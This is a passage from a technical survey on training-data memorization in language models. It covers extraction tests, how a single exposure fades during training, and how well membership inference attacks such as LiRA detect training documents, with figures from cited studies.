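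A single wrong token fails the test. Fine-tuning experiments by Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, show how quickly recall can appear as a result. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to reasoning problems, using fewer unique examples and more epochs while keeping the number of updates fixed. The chance of 32 correct tokens in a row is calculated from the model's token accuracy, assuming that errors are independent.

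| Epochs | Unique examples | Training tokens predicted correctly | Chance of 32 correct in a row | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 0.01% | 17.2% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 7% | 36.5% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 52% | 38.5% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0% | over 98% | 38.8% |

Validation loss rose with repetition, yet the model solved more benchmark problems, partly because repetition taught it to finish its answers. It did so 24% of the time after one epoch and 89% after 32. A developer can therefore have good reasons to train well past the point where the gap becomes wide. Too much repetition can still hurt, though, as in the same study a 4-billion-parameter model's score peaked at 29.1% after 8 epochs and fell to 12.4% after 128.

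Chatbots usually sample their output at random instead of generating greedily, so Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization through probabilistic discoverable extraction*, proposed a test based on probabilities. Let q be the probability that the model, given the opening, samples exactly the right continuation. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, or e raised to minus their total loss. The chance of at least one exact match in n attempts is

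1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

and the investigator chooses n and the chance that counts as memorization.

If the model gives each of a passage's 32 tokens a probability of 0.9, the probability q of producing the whole passage in one attempt is 3.4%, and a hundred attempts have a 97% chance of producing it at least once. If one token's probability falls to 0.4 and a wrong alternative has 0.5, greedy decoding picks the wrong token and fails, but a hundred sampled attempts still have a 79% chance of success. At a more ordinary loss of 3 nats per token, q is about 10⁻⁴², so no realistic number of attempts would succeed. Verbatim recall therefore requires a loss close to zero on the passage, which is possible even when the average generalization gap is small.

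### Model size, repetition and prompt length

The best-known early measurements come from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), which tested models with up to 6 billion parameters. The share of test sequences that a model reproduced rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the model's size, the number of copies in the training data and the length of the prompt. A tenfold increase in model size raised this share by about 19 percentage points. For the largest model, lengthening the prompt from 50 to 450 tokens raised it from 33% to 65%. These percentages are much higher than a random sample of the training data would give, because the test set was chosen to include many heavily repeated sequences.

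Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, measured memorization during training as the share of training tokens that a model predicted correctly. Larger models needed fewer exposures to reach a given share, and they forgot less. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested whether they could use a small model or an early checkpoint to predict which sequences a large model would eventually memorize. They used Pythia, a family of open models with public training data and many checkpoints. Small models missed many of the sequences that the largest one memorized.

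Later work mostly supports the direction of these results but changes how they are interpreted. Cooper and colleagues made a comparison with unseen passages and showed that some successful extractions are just good predictions. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, therefore separated text that follows a predictable pattern from text that the model has memorized, and grouped the memorized text by how many copies were in the training data. Deduplication experiments, which remove copies before training, confirm that repetition is a cause of recall.

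Tests for exact recall also miss gradual effects. Biderman and colleagues found that a sequence's position in training had little effect on whether Pythia memorized it, whereas Bergsma and colleagues found that position clearly affected loss. They suggest that exact reproduction is too coarse a measure to detect such differences. In experiments that insert documents into training, loss also changes after too few exposures to produce recall.

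### How much a model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* estimates a model's storage capacity by training on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so any improvement over chance must come from memorization. The small models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much data they saw. On real text, models memorized individual examples until this capacity was full. Given more data than they could memorize, they memorized less about each example and relied more on general patterns.

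If the same figure holds for much larger models, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct could store about 115 billion bits. Its pretraining data contained about 3 billion documents, which leaves about 38 bits for each. A token predicted with a loss of 3 nats takes 4.3 bits to store, so 38 bits would cover about nine such tokens, far fewer than the 32 that the extraction test requires. Even nine is an overestimate, since general knowledge of language has to fit in the same space.

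However, a model need not divide its capacity evenly. A passage takes the same space to store whether it appears once or a thousand times, but storing the repeated passage lowers the total training loss a thousand times as much. As data outgrows capacity, the model should store less of the average document, and the passages it can still recite should mostly be heavily repeated ones. Repetition can affect a model even when the repeated text would fill only a small part of its capacity. The pool of repeated text that did the most damage in Chudnovsky and colleagues' 344-million-parameter model would take about 20 million bits to store, less than 2% of the model's estimated capacity.

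### How memorized text separates from other text in Pythia

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, examined how each part of a training step affects a memorized sequence. A step combines several pushes on the parameters: one from each example in the batch, one from weight decay and one from momentum, which carries over earlier gradients. For a sequence x, the effect of each push is

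change in loss on x = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

Sensitivity is how strongly the loss on x responds when the parameters move, and update size is how far the push moves them. Alignment ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive if the push lowers the loss on x, negative if it raises the loss, and zero if the push is in an unrelated direction. The effects of all the pushes add up to the exact change in loss for the step.

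For each of several Pythia models, the researchers sampled 32 "recited" and 32 "recollected" sequences. The finished model reproduces both kinds, but recited sequences have more than five copies in the training data and recollected sequences have five or fewer. The controls were two groups of 32 sequences that the model does not reproduce, matched by number of copies. At each checkpoint, the researchers simulated a training step with the sampled sequences added to the batch. The results therefore show the effect an exposure would have had at that point, not the effects of the actual exposures. Because Pythia's public checkpoints lack the optimizer's internal state, the researchers left out momentum and estimated another part of the calculation.

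In the one-billion-parameter model, the loss on recited sequences separated from the loss on the controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected sequences did so by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in memorized sequences, almost double the share for the controls. Many of these sequences passed the exact test only later.

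The groups differed most clearly in how well each sequence aligned with its own update. This alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited text, about 0.25 for recollected text and 0.18 for the controls. Updates from other training data tended to raise the loss on recited sequences but had little average effect on recollected ones. Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited text needs repeated exposures to stay memorized because other training keeps overwriting it. They also conclude that recollected text lies in directions that other training rarely disturbs.

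This explanation is plausible, but the causation could also run the other way. After many repetitions, a model gives a passage a higher probability than ordinary text would justify, so training on ordinary text would lower that probability. The opposition would then result from the repetition rather than explain why the passage needed it. The recollected group may also have had more exposures than its label suggests, because the count included only exact copies of the 32-token continuation, not near-duplicates.

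The researchers also tested whether these measurements could predict which of the 128 sequences the finished model would reproduce. At step 10,000, loss alone classified 84.4% of them correctly, and adding the new measurements raised this to 90.6%, a difference of only eight sequences. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the improvement was larger, from 77.3% to 88.3%, or 14 sequences. Between 10% and 20% of the supposedly memorized sequences failed the extraction test when the researchers repeated it, probably because small numerical differences changed a few tokens where the top choices were nearly tied. A probabilistic test would be less sensitive to these near-ties.

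Eichin and colleagues agree with Tirumala and colleagues that larger models forget less, but briefly report that their results contradict the claim that larger models memorize faster. The two studies are hard to compare because Tirumala and colleagues measured progress on the training text as a whole, while Eichin and colleagues took a separate sample for each model from the sequences it eventually memorized. Larger models memorize more sequences, so their samples may include harder ones. A fairer comparison would follow the same sequences, with the same number of exposures, in models of every size.

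### Why recall does not identify a copy

A model that reproduces a long and unusual passage has almost certainly trained on it, but the output does not show which document the model learned it from. Identical copies of the passage produce the same gradient when the model's parameters and the preceding text are the same. Training adds the effects of these copies to one set of parameters without recording the source of each effect.

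The poem on the Skerrow page shows that the question may not have a single answer. If 1,000 websites carry the poem and the model needs about 50 exposures to recite it, no single copy has any influence by the leave-one-out standard, but the model could not recite the poem if all the copies were removed. The copies caused the recital together, and the output gives no evidence for crediting the Skerrow page over the other 999.

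Looking inside the model does not obviously help trace a recited text to its source. Eichin and colleagues disabled a single attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, in the one-billion-parameter model, and the model stopped reciting nearly all of the 64 memorized sequences. The loss on the controls rose by about 0.25 nats per token. In models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, they found no single head with this effect. A head that helps the model recite many unrelated texts does not point to the source of any one of them.

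Differences between copies are more useful. If only one website misprints a line of the poem and the model repeats the misprint, the recital points to that website or to others that copied it. A long passage from just before the poem on one page may also prompt the recital better than a passage of the same length from another page. The order in which the copies appeared in training could suggest which ones most affected the finished model, but an investigator would need the developer's records to know that order.

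## What a single exposure leaves in a model and how fast it fades

Most documents in a large pretraining run appear only once, and the finished model cannot recite them. To measure the effect of one exposure, researchers insert known texts into a training run and compare the resulting model with one whose training differed only in those texts. A single exposure makes a document slightly more predictable to the model on average, and most of that gain can disappear as training continues. How much remains at the end depends on the learning rate when the document appeared and on how much training followed.

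### Comparing a model with its twin

Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, developed an early version of the method. They took a partly trained model, trained one copy on some inserted examples, and then continued training both that copy and one without the examples on the same kind of ordinary data. They counted an example as forgotten once a privacy attack on it no longer succeeded above a chosen rate. For a language model with 110 million parameters, they inserted 1 to 100 copies of each of several strings of random tokens into the training data. Within 10,000 steps, the inserted strings were no easier to pick out than random strings the model had never trained on.

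Banaei and colleagues applied the idea to real documents and a developer's own training recipe. The mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B processes 50 billion tokens in 23,852 updates, while the learning rate falls linearly to zero. The Allen Institute for AI has released the starting checkpoint, the data and the random seed that fixes the data's order, so the researchers could use the institute's finished model as the twin and train only one new model. The new model used the same data in the same order, except that copies of 7,814 documents replaced about 0.2% of the text.

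Each inserted document had a partner from the same source, with a similar length and a similar loss before the stage began. A coin flip decided which of the two went in. For any document d, the researchers computed

gain(d) = log probability per token under the new model − log probability per token under the twin

and estimated the effect of exposure as the average gain of the inserted documents minus the average gain of their partners. Subtracting the twin's score removes differences in how predictable the documents are. Subtracting the partner's gain removes changes that come from training on similar text.

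The main results concern 4,832 pairs of scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, with one copy of each inserted document. To check that these documents were new to the model, the researchers searched about nine terabytes of earlier training data and replaced any document that shared a passage of 40 or more words with that data.

### Why a clear average does not identify a document

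The average effect of 0.0221 nats per token adds up to about 90 nats over a text of 4,096 tokens, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. Even so, the test identifies only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

Longer documents would not solve the problem. For papers of at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC rose from 0.587 when the researchers scored the first 16 tokens to 0.726 when they scored the first 4,096, but scoring the rest of each paper added only 0.003.

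Most of the noise comes from differences between whole documents. The held-out partners were in neither model's training data, yet their gains had a standard deviation of 0.0286 nats per token. The differences between two official runs that used the same data in different random orders had a standard deviation of only 0.0075 on unseen documents, so the ordinary randomness of training explains little of the noise. The main source is probably the 67 million tokens of other inserted text, which made some unseen documents more predictable than others. Differences in software and hardware between the two models' training runs may also contribute.

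The noise varies by source. StackExchange posts and scientific papers had similar average effects, 0.0251 and 0.0232 nats per token, but the AUC was 0.962 for the posts and 0.718 for the papers. A single threshold for all documents had to be high enough to exclude unseen papers, which had the highest scores, so it missed many of the posts. With a separate threshold for each source, the test detected 52% of member posts from StackExchange, 5.5% of member papers, and 16.5% of members overall. Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its token-level noise as well raised the overall figure to 31.4%. An investigator needs suitable non-members from each source to set these thresholds.

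The size of the effect explains why about a dozen pairs are enough for a collection test. It is 0.71 standard deviations of the difference between partners, so for an 80% chance of detection with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of pairs required is roughly

((1.64 + 0.84) / 0.71)² ≈ 12

and when the researchers repeatedly drew 13 of the observed pairs at random, the test succeeded 81% of the time. With a twin trained in a different data order, 14 pairs are enough. With only the public checkpoint from before mid-training as the reference model, the number rises to 87. Without any reference, the loss alone gives an AUC of 0.519.

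### Papers that neither model had trained on

Unseen arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token, compared with 0.0107 for unseen Wikipedia pages and 0.0066 for unseen StackExchange posts. The papers probably gained more because about 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv.

This spillover can invalidate a collection test that uses the wrong comparison texts. When Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 unseen arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A larger collection would make this error even more likely.

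The trace left by including a document in training also carries over only partly to other versions of that document. The researchers trained on the LaTeX source of some papers, the code used to typeset them, and then scored the same papers as text from PDF files. The effect was about 35% as large as on the LaTeX source (confidence interval 10% to 53%). An investigator whose copy of a document differs from the one in the training data may therefore find a much weaker signal.

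### What a positive result means

The chance that a flagged document really was in the training data depends on how common members are among the candidates. If p is the share of candidates that are members, then

precision = p × (true-positive rate) / [p × (true-positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false-positive rate)]

In the earlier example of 200 members among 100,000 candidates, p is 0.2%, so the precision is

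0.002 × 0.038 / (0.002 × 0.038 + 0.998 × 0.01) = 0.8%

Precision rises to 17% if 5% of candidates are members and to 79% if half are. An investigator with good independent reasons to suspect a document can therefore learn more from a positive result than one who screens a large archive.

A stricter threshold does not help here. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the same test catches only 0.19% of members, so its precision falls to about 0.4%. The score that adjusts for token-level noise catches 2.94% at that rate, but its precision is still below 6%.

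### More copies

Banaei and colleagues also inserted some arXiv papers several times, spread across the stage.

| Copies | Average effect, nats per token | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |

The effect was 0.3281 at 16 copies and 0.7258 at 32, so it grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies. Spacing seems to have mattered little, since papers with four copies packed into 1% of the stage had an effect of 0.0757, close to the 0.0802 for four copies spread out. The detection rates are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each number of copies above one. Even with eight copies, precision is only about 13% when 0.2% of candidates are members.

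*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range. Hubble is a family of open models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Each standard model has a perturbed twin, and the researchers randomly assigned book passages, invented biographies and test questions to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the twin's training data. For the perturbed 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, they measured how well the loss alone, with no reference model, separated inserted texts from those assigned zero copies. Across three kinds of text, the AUC was 0.53 to 0.54 for a single copy, 0.73 to 0.90 for 16 copies and at least 0.996 for 64.

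Loss also showed an effect at fewer copies than verbatim recall did. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, loss was significantly lower on Wikipedia passages with four copies in the training data than on passages the model had not trained on. Verbatim recall did not differ until passages had 16 copies.

### Why the final checkpoint hides forgetting

Among documents from the first 90% of OLMo's mid-training stage, early ones had nearly as large an effect on the finished model as later ones. Someone with only the final checkpoint could conclude that the effect of a single exposure lasts through 45 billion tokens of further training without fading.

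Banaei and colleagues scored the documents on checkpoints saved every 1,000 updates. The effect was close to zero until the document's copy came up in training, then jumped and began to fade. In the table, the final effect is the first measured effect multiplied by the share that remained.

| When the copy came up | Effect at the next checkpoint | Share remaining at the end | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
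| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | about 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | about 0.018 |

Early documents produced larger updates than late ones because the learning rate was higher, but those updates also faded more because more training followed. The two effects nearly cancel in this stage, which is a coincidence of its learning-rate schedule.

Forgetting is probably greater than the table shows, because the next checkpoint came an average of 495 updates after the copy, when some of the initial gain had already faded. This delay may be one reason the measured effect was only four times as large for early documents as for late ones, although the learning rate was about eleven times as high. Across all placements, 68% of the measured peak effect remained after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000.

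### The learning-rate schedule

The usual training method for language models, AdamW, multiplies the parameters by a number slightly below 1 at each step and then adds an update:

new parameters = (1 − ηλ) × old parameters − η × update

where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of weight decay. Bergsma and colleagues use this rule to calculate how much weight the update from step i has in the final parameters:

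cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (product of (1 − ηⱼλ) over all later steps j)

A high learning rate at step i makes the update larger, and high learning rates afterwards shrink it.

Weight decay shrank updates only slightly in OLMo's mid-training stage. The learning rate started at about 0.000074 and the weight decay coefficient λ was 0.1, so weight decay alone would have left about 93% of an update from step 2,000 by the end of the stage. But the effect on loss fell to 21% or less. Most of the forgetting must therefore have come from later updates that moved the parameters in conflicting directions. Eichin and colleagues observed such conflicting updates for recited text in Pythia.

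Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, likewise found that models forget faster than weight decay alone would predict. They use weight decay to set an upper limit on how much of an early update can survive. This limit can be very low for long runs with higher learning rates. They estimate that OLMo-7B and Meta's Llama 3 405B have forgotten the data from the start of their training.

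Bergsma and colleagues allow for the conflicting updates by discounting early steps. If t is the fraction of training completed when a batch comes up, they predict that the final model's loss on that batch will be lower than its loss on unseen text by an amount proportional to

c(t)^p × t^m

where p and m are constants fitted to experiments. With some schedules, the most recent data do not leave the largest traces. In one run with a 610-million-parameter model, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The finished model had the lowest loss on batches from shortly before the drop, because later steps were too small to leave much of a trace or to erase the earlier ones. When the learning rate falls steadily to zero, the lowest point comes slightly before the end.

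Jagielski and colleagues saw the same pattern in an image classifier whose learning rate fell tenfold after 60 passes over the data. The model forgot examples inserted just before the drop much more slowly than those inserted just after it. An investigator therefore needs to know both when a document appeared in training and the learning-rate schedule to estimate how strong its trace should be.

### One passage in a small model

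Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, tested the effect of changing a single text sequence. They trained 32 models with 124 million parameters each from scratch, using eight random seeds and four versions of the data for each seed. The versions differed only at step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate reached its peak. In three versions, one of the 256 sequences in that batch contained a 194-token passage about Jimmie Nicol, who briefly replaced Ringo Starr in the Beatles, or about an invented Beatles pianist, or a string of random characters. The fourth kept the original text. Before that step, models with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical.

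Fifty steps later, the models had learned the prose passages. Loss on the invented passage was 0.039 nats per token lower in models trained on it than in models trained on the real one, and the corresponding difference for the real passage was 0.044. Both differences had the same sign for all eight seeds. By the end of training, they were 0.0095 and −0.0093, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

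The experiment could not rule out a small remaining trace. It had an 80% chance of detecting a final effect of 0.025 nats for the invented passage and 0.079 for the real one. An undiminished effect would probably have shown up for the invented passage, so that trace probably faded at least partly. For the real passage, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the original 0.044 nats. If the invented passage's effect had fallen to 21% of its early size, as it did for the early documents in OLMo's mid-training, about 0.008 nats would have remained. That is far below the detection limit, so the two studies are compatible.

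The change in predictions faded, but the change to the parameters grew as training continued. The distance between a model's parameters and its twin's was almost zero 50 steps after the passage. It had reached nearly its final size by the midpoint of training, and at the end it was 44% of the typical distance between two models with different seeds. Random characters produced about as much separation as fluent prose, so the final distance did not indicate what the passage contained.

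An investigator with perfect training records might still identify the text. Jagielski and colleagues trained a small image classifier on data in a fixed order and considered an attacker who knew that order and all the other data. By replaying the training with and without an example, the attacker could determine with 97% accuracy whether the model had trained on it, even after 95 further passes over the data. An attacker without this information steadily lost the ability to tell whether the example had been used.

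They also analyzed the problem of estimating a mean from bell-curve data. Two runs start from the same point, take one step on opposite examples v and −v, and then train on k random examples that the attacker does not know. The learning rate is constant. They prove that a standard measure of how far apart the possible outcomes are, the Rényi divergence of order α, is at most

(2α/k) × vᵀΣ⁻¹v

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. The bound falls in proportion to 1/k, and it is larger for unusual examples, for which vᵀΣ⁻¹v is large. In this problem, forgetting comes from the investigator's uncertainty about the rest of the training data, which increasingly hides the effect of the first example.

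### Learning and forgetting facts

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked the same process for facts. They continued training OLMo models from saved checkpoints and inserted passages about invented people and institutions, either once or ten times at intervals of 100 steps. They measured the probability the models assigned to key phrases in sentences about those facts. Each exposure raised the probability over the next few steps before it began to fall. With repeated exposures, the gains accumulated because each passage arrived before the previous gain had disappeared.

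The share of the gain that a model lost between t₁ and t₂ steps after its peak was roughly

a × log(t₂/t₁)

so each doubling of the elapsed time removed about the same share. At the middle checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model, a was 0.25 for exact recall after identical copies and 0.21 after paraphrases. The figures from OLMo's mid-training follow a similar pattern, falling from 68% to 39% as the elapsed time roughly tripled and to 19% as it roughly tripled again.

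If this line continues, the gain eventually reaches zero. Chang and colleagues therefore propose a "learnability threshold", a maximum gap between mentions of a fact beyond which its gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. The ferry time on the Skerrow page, which appears only once, would be lost in a long enough run. But that prediction depends on extending a fitted line beyond the measurements, and the real curve could flatten out before reaching zero.

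The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the one-billion-parameter model, but later checkpoints of the same model did not gain more than earlier ones. Reducing the batch size by a factor of 16 made the immediate gain larger, but the gain was projected to disappear dozens of times sooner, measured in tokens. The latest checkpoint forgot identical copies more slowly because its learning rate was lower. This difference disappeared when every checkpoint used the same constant learning rate.

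### Fresh text and the timing of copies

Training on more fresh text weakens the traces of older text. In Hubble, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the inserted texts less than the one trained on 100 billion, with the same number of copies in both. Bordt and colleagues measured how much better models answered benchmark questions that had appeared in their training data. Twelve copies raised the accuracy of a 124-million-parameter model by 18 percentage points when it trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. At about 300 tokens per parameter, the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

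They also trained OLMo-7B on benchmark questions four times each, which raised its accuracy on them by an average of 17 points. Continuing for 13% of the remaining pretraining removed 87% of that increase. These results do not show that every trace had gone, because a model can return to its original answers while its loss on the questions remains slightly lower.

In Hubble, Wei and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted copies of certain texts during only one part of the run. When all the copies appeared in the first quarter, the final model had not memorized them by the researchers' measures. When they all appeared in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model with copies spread throughout the run. The researchers recommend placing sensitive material early in training, which would also make that material harder for an outsider to trace.

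The mid-training result does not contradict this, because the near-equality of early and late documents depended on a particular learning-rate schedule. Hubble's models also started from scratch, whereas OLMo had already trained on 4 trillion tokens before mid-training began. Bordt and colleagues cite evidence that models forget text faster when they see it before learning useful general patterns.

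### What survives post-training

Banaei and colleagues put both OLMo models through the same official post-training. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the average effect of one exposure from 0.0221 to 0.0155 nats per token. The effect rose to 0.0199 after preference training and was 0.0196 after reinforcement learning, or 89% of its original value. This partial recovery suggests that fine-tuning temporarily masked some of the effect. The later stages may have erased little of it because their learning rates were low; the rate in reinforcement learning was less than 1% of the rate at the start of mid-training.

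Identification became harder after post-training, even though the average effect barely changed. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697 overall and from 0.962 to 0.745 for StackExchange posts, while the share of members identified at a 1% false positive rate stayed between 3% and 6%. The documents with the strongest traces also changed, with a correlation of only 0.32 between a pair's effect before and after post-training. The formula for the collection test implies that an investigator would need about 20 matched pairs to detect the collection after post-training, compared with about 12 before.

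## How well membership can be detected as epochs, data and model size change

The insertion experiments in OLMo 2 used a twin model that differed only in the inserted documents. An investigator studying someone else's model rarely has such a twin, and how much they can detect depends heavily on what they have instead. Attacks that use only the suspect model, called the target, do little better than guessing on most pretraining text. The strongest well-studied attack trains dozens of comparable models, and even its AUC has stayed below 0.7 on models trained for one pass over a typical amount of data. Further passes over the same data raise the AUC quickly.

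### Attacks that use only the target

The simplest attack calls a text a member if the target model's loss on it falls below a threshold. This treats all texts as equally predictable before training. Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on an image classifier, using equal numbers of members and non-members, and found it better at ruling images out than at identifying members. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, while all of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members.

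Other attacks are meant to correct for how predictable a text is. One divides the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib. Min-K% averages the log probabilities of only the least probable tokens, such as the bottom 20%. Min-K%++ also adjusts each token's log probability for the average and spread of the model's log probabilities at that position.

These corrections barely helped on the matched pairs in OLMo 2. Banaei and colleagues report an AUC of 0.519 for the plain loss, 0.517 for zlib, 0.527 for Min-K% and 0.559 for Min-K%++. No attack of this kind identified more than 1.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Because the pairs were matched for difficulty, the results suggest that these scores mostly measure difficulty.

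### Adding a reference model

Subtracting the target's loss from a reference model's corrects for difficulty more directly, and it works better the closer the reference is to the target. For single exposures in OLMo 2, the AUC was:

| Reference model | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.519 |
| Public checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 |
| Model trained on the same data in a different order | 0.745 |
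| Exact twin | 0.767 |

The public checkpoint is a weak reference because it has not been through mid-training, so the difference in loss includes everything else the target learned in that stage. A retrained model is nearly as good a reference as the twin, but an outsider would need the developer's recipe and a close copy of the data to build one.

An investigator who lacks data similar to the training data can have the target model generate text and train a reference model on it. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) describes one such attack, self-prompt calibration.

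### LiRA step by step

One reference model gives an idea of what the loss on a text would be without training on it. It does not show how much that loss varies between training runs, or how far training on the text would lower it. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, estimates these quantities by training many reference models:

1. Draw many random training sets from the same kind of data as the target's, so that each candidate text is in about half of them.
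2. Train a reference model on each set, using the target's recipe.
3. Measure the loss on the candidate under every reference model, keeping the models that trained on it ("in") apart from those that did not ("out").
4. Fit a bell curve to each group of losses.
5. Measure the target's loss on the candidate and compute

Λ = (height of the "in" curve at that loss) / (height of the "out" curve at that loss)

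6. Call the candidate a member if Λ exceeds a threshold set on known non-members.

Suppose the "in" models have an average loss of 2.90 nats per token on one text and the "out" models 2.94, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in both groups. If the target's loss is 2.90, Λ is e², or about 7.4, which favors membership. On an easier text, the averages are 1.50 and 1.51, with the same standard deviation, and the target's loss is 1.52. Λ is then about 0.7, which slightly favors non-membership. A loss threshold would instead rank the easier text as more likely to be a member, because the target's loss on it is lower.

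A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says that a likelihood ratio catches the most members possible at any given false-positive rate. LiRA only approximates that ideal test, because it reduces the whole model to one number per text and assumes bell curves. (For classifiers, Carlini and colleagues replace the loss with log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct label, because it follows a bell curve more closely.)

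LiRA caught 1.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% when tested on a small language model trained for 20 epochs on sentences from Wikipedia, while the loss threshold caught 0.1%. Subtracting the average loss of models trained without the example caught 1.1%, so most of the improvement on text came from adjusting for how hard each example is to predict. The advantage was larger on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, where LiRA caught 8.4% of members and the loss threshold caught almost none.

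The full attack needs new models for each new batch of candidates. An "offline" version needs less computation because it uses only "out" models, which the investigator can train in advance. It checks whether the target does surprisingly well compared with them. Banaei and colleagues point out that with a single reference model and the same assumed spread for every document, offline LiRA ranks documents exactly as the simple difference in loss does.

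LiRA's results also show that the generalization gap only partly predicts membership risk. Carlini and colleagues attacked three image classifiers with 100% accuracy on their training data. The models' accuracy on new images was 90% for CIFAR-10, 65% for ImageNet and 60% for CIFAR-100, and the attack's AUC rose with the gap. At low false-positive rates, however, the CIFAR-10 model was easier to attack than the ImageNet model, although its gap was less than a third as wide. In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd and Shilov (2025) found that the AUC of the plain loss attack predicted LiRA's true-positive rate on five language models with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. A developer might therefore estimate a model's overall exposure from its losses on training and test data, but this would not show which texts are exposed.

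### Why many reported successes were artifacts

To test an attack, researchers need texts they know were in the training data and texts they know were not. Several benchmarks used dates to tell them apart. WikiMIA, for example, takes Wikipedia text from before 2017 as members and text from after 2023 as non-members. The two groups also differ in topics, names and style, so an attack can separate them without detecting any effect of training. Reported AUCs on benchmarks of this type are about 0.8, according to *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study that compared one pass with two. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed that simple classifiers with no access to the model could beat the best reported attacks.

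Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, instead compared the training and held-out portions of the same public text collection. In controlled tests like this one, existing attacks often did barely better than guessing. Even this comparison is imperfect, because held-out documents can share long passages with the training data. The researchers kept held-out documents that shared up to 80% of their 13-word sequences with the training data.

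*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter benchmark, which limits the overlap to 20% and matches members to non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. A classifier trained on word counts alone did no better than chance on it. On one collection of web pages about mathematics, removing the matching raised the AUC of the loss attack by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib attack by 0.31, so a poor comparison can hide a real signal or create a false one.

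### How epochs change the result

Hayes and colleagues ran the largest test of LiRA on language models. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, using up to 50 million texts per model. Each training set was a random half of a larger pool, so members and non-members came from the same source. Most attacks used 128 reference models. Doubling the number of reference models from about that level raised the AUC by only 0.2%, so the results are probably close to the best LiRA can do in this setting.

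Replacing one pass over a dataset with two passes over half of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744, and the second pass seems to have caused most of the rise. The AUC was 0.628 after the first pass over the half-sized dataset, so halving the data made little difference by itself. The comparison is imperfect because the learning rate was still fairly high when the first pass ended.

Membership also becomes easier to detect over longer runs. For a model with 140 million parameters trained on 7 million texts, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one epoch to 0.797 after ten. With the same architecture and about 500,000 texts, it rose from 0.604 after one epoch to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and was close to 1 after thirteen. Membership was easier to detect after two epochs on the small dataset than after ten on the large one, so the number of epochs is a poor guide to detectability unless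 the amount of unique data is also known.

These increases are averages over all thresholds. At very low false-positive rates, attacks sometimes detected fewer members after later epochs than after earlier ones, perhaps because small differences between runs strongly affect the results at those rates. More epochs strengthen the evidence about training texts on average, but these experiments do not show that more epochs steadily increase the number of texts an investigator can identify with near certainty.

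### How model size and fresh data change the result

Developers usually train larger models on more text. Hayes and colleagues followed a common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, with a single epoch, and found no steady trend:

| Parameters (millions) | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.592 |
| 44 | 0.620 |
| 85 | 0.699 |
| 140 | 0.678 |
| 302 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 0.553 |

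The formula trace(H⁻¹C)/n offers a possible reason why there might be no trend. If the trace grows in proportion to the number of parameters, increasing data and parameters by the same factor leaves the gap unchanged. The formula does not explain the large jumps between neighboring model sizes. Hayes and colleagues suggest that small differences between training runs may be partly responsible, and that a different rule for choosing the amount of data might give steadier results.

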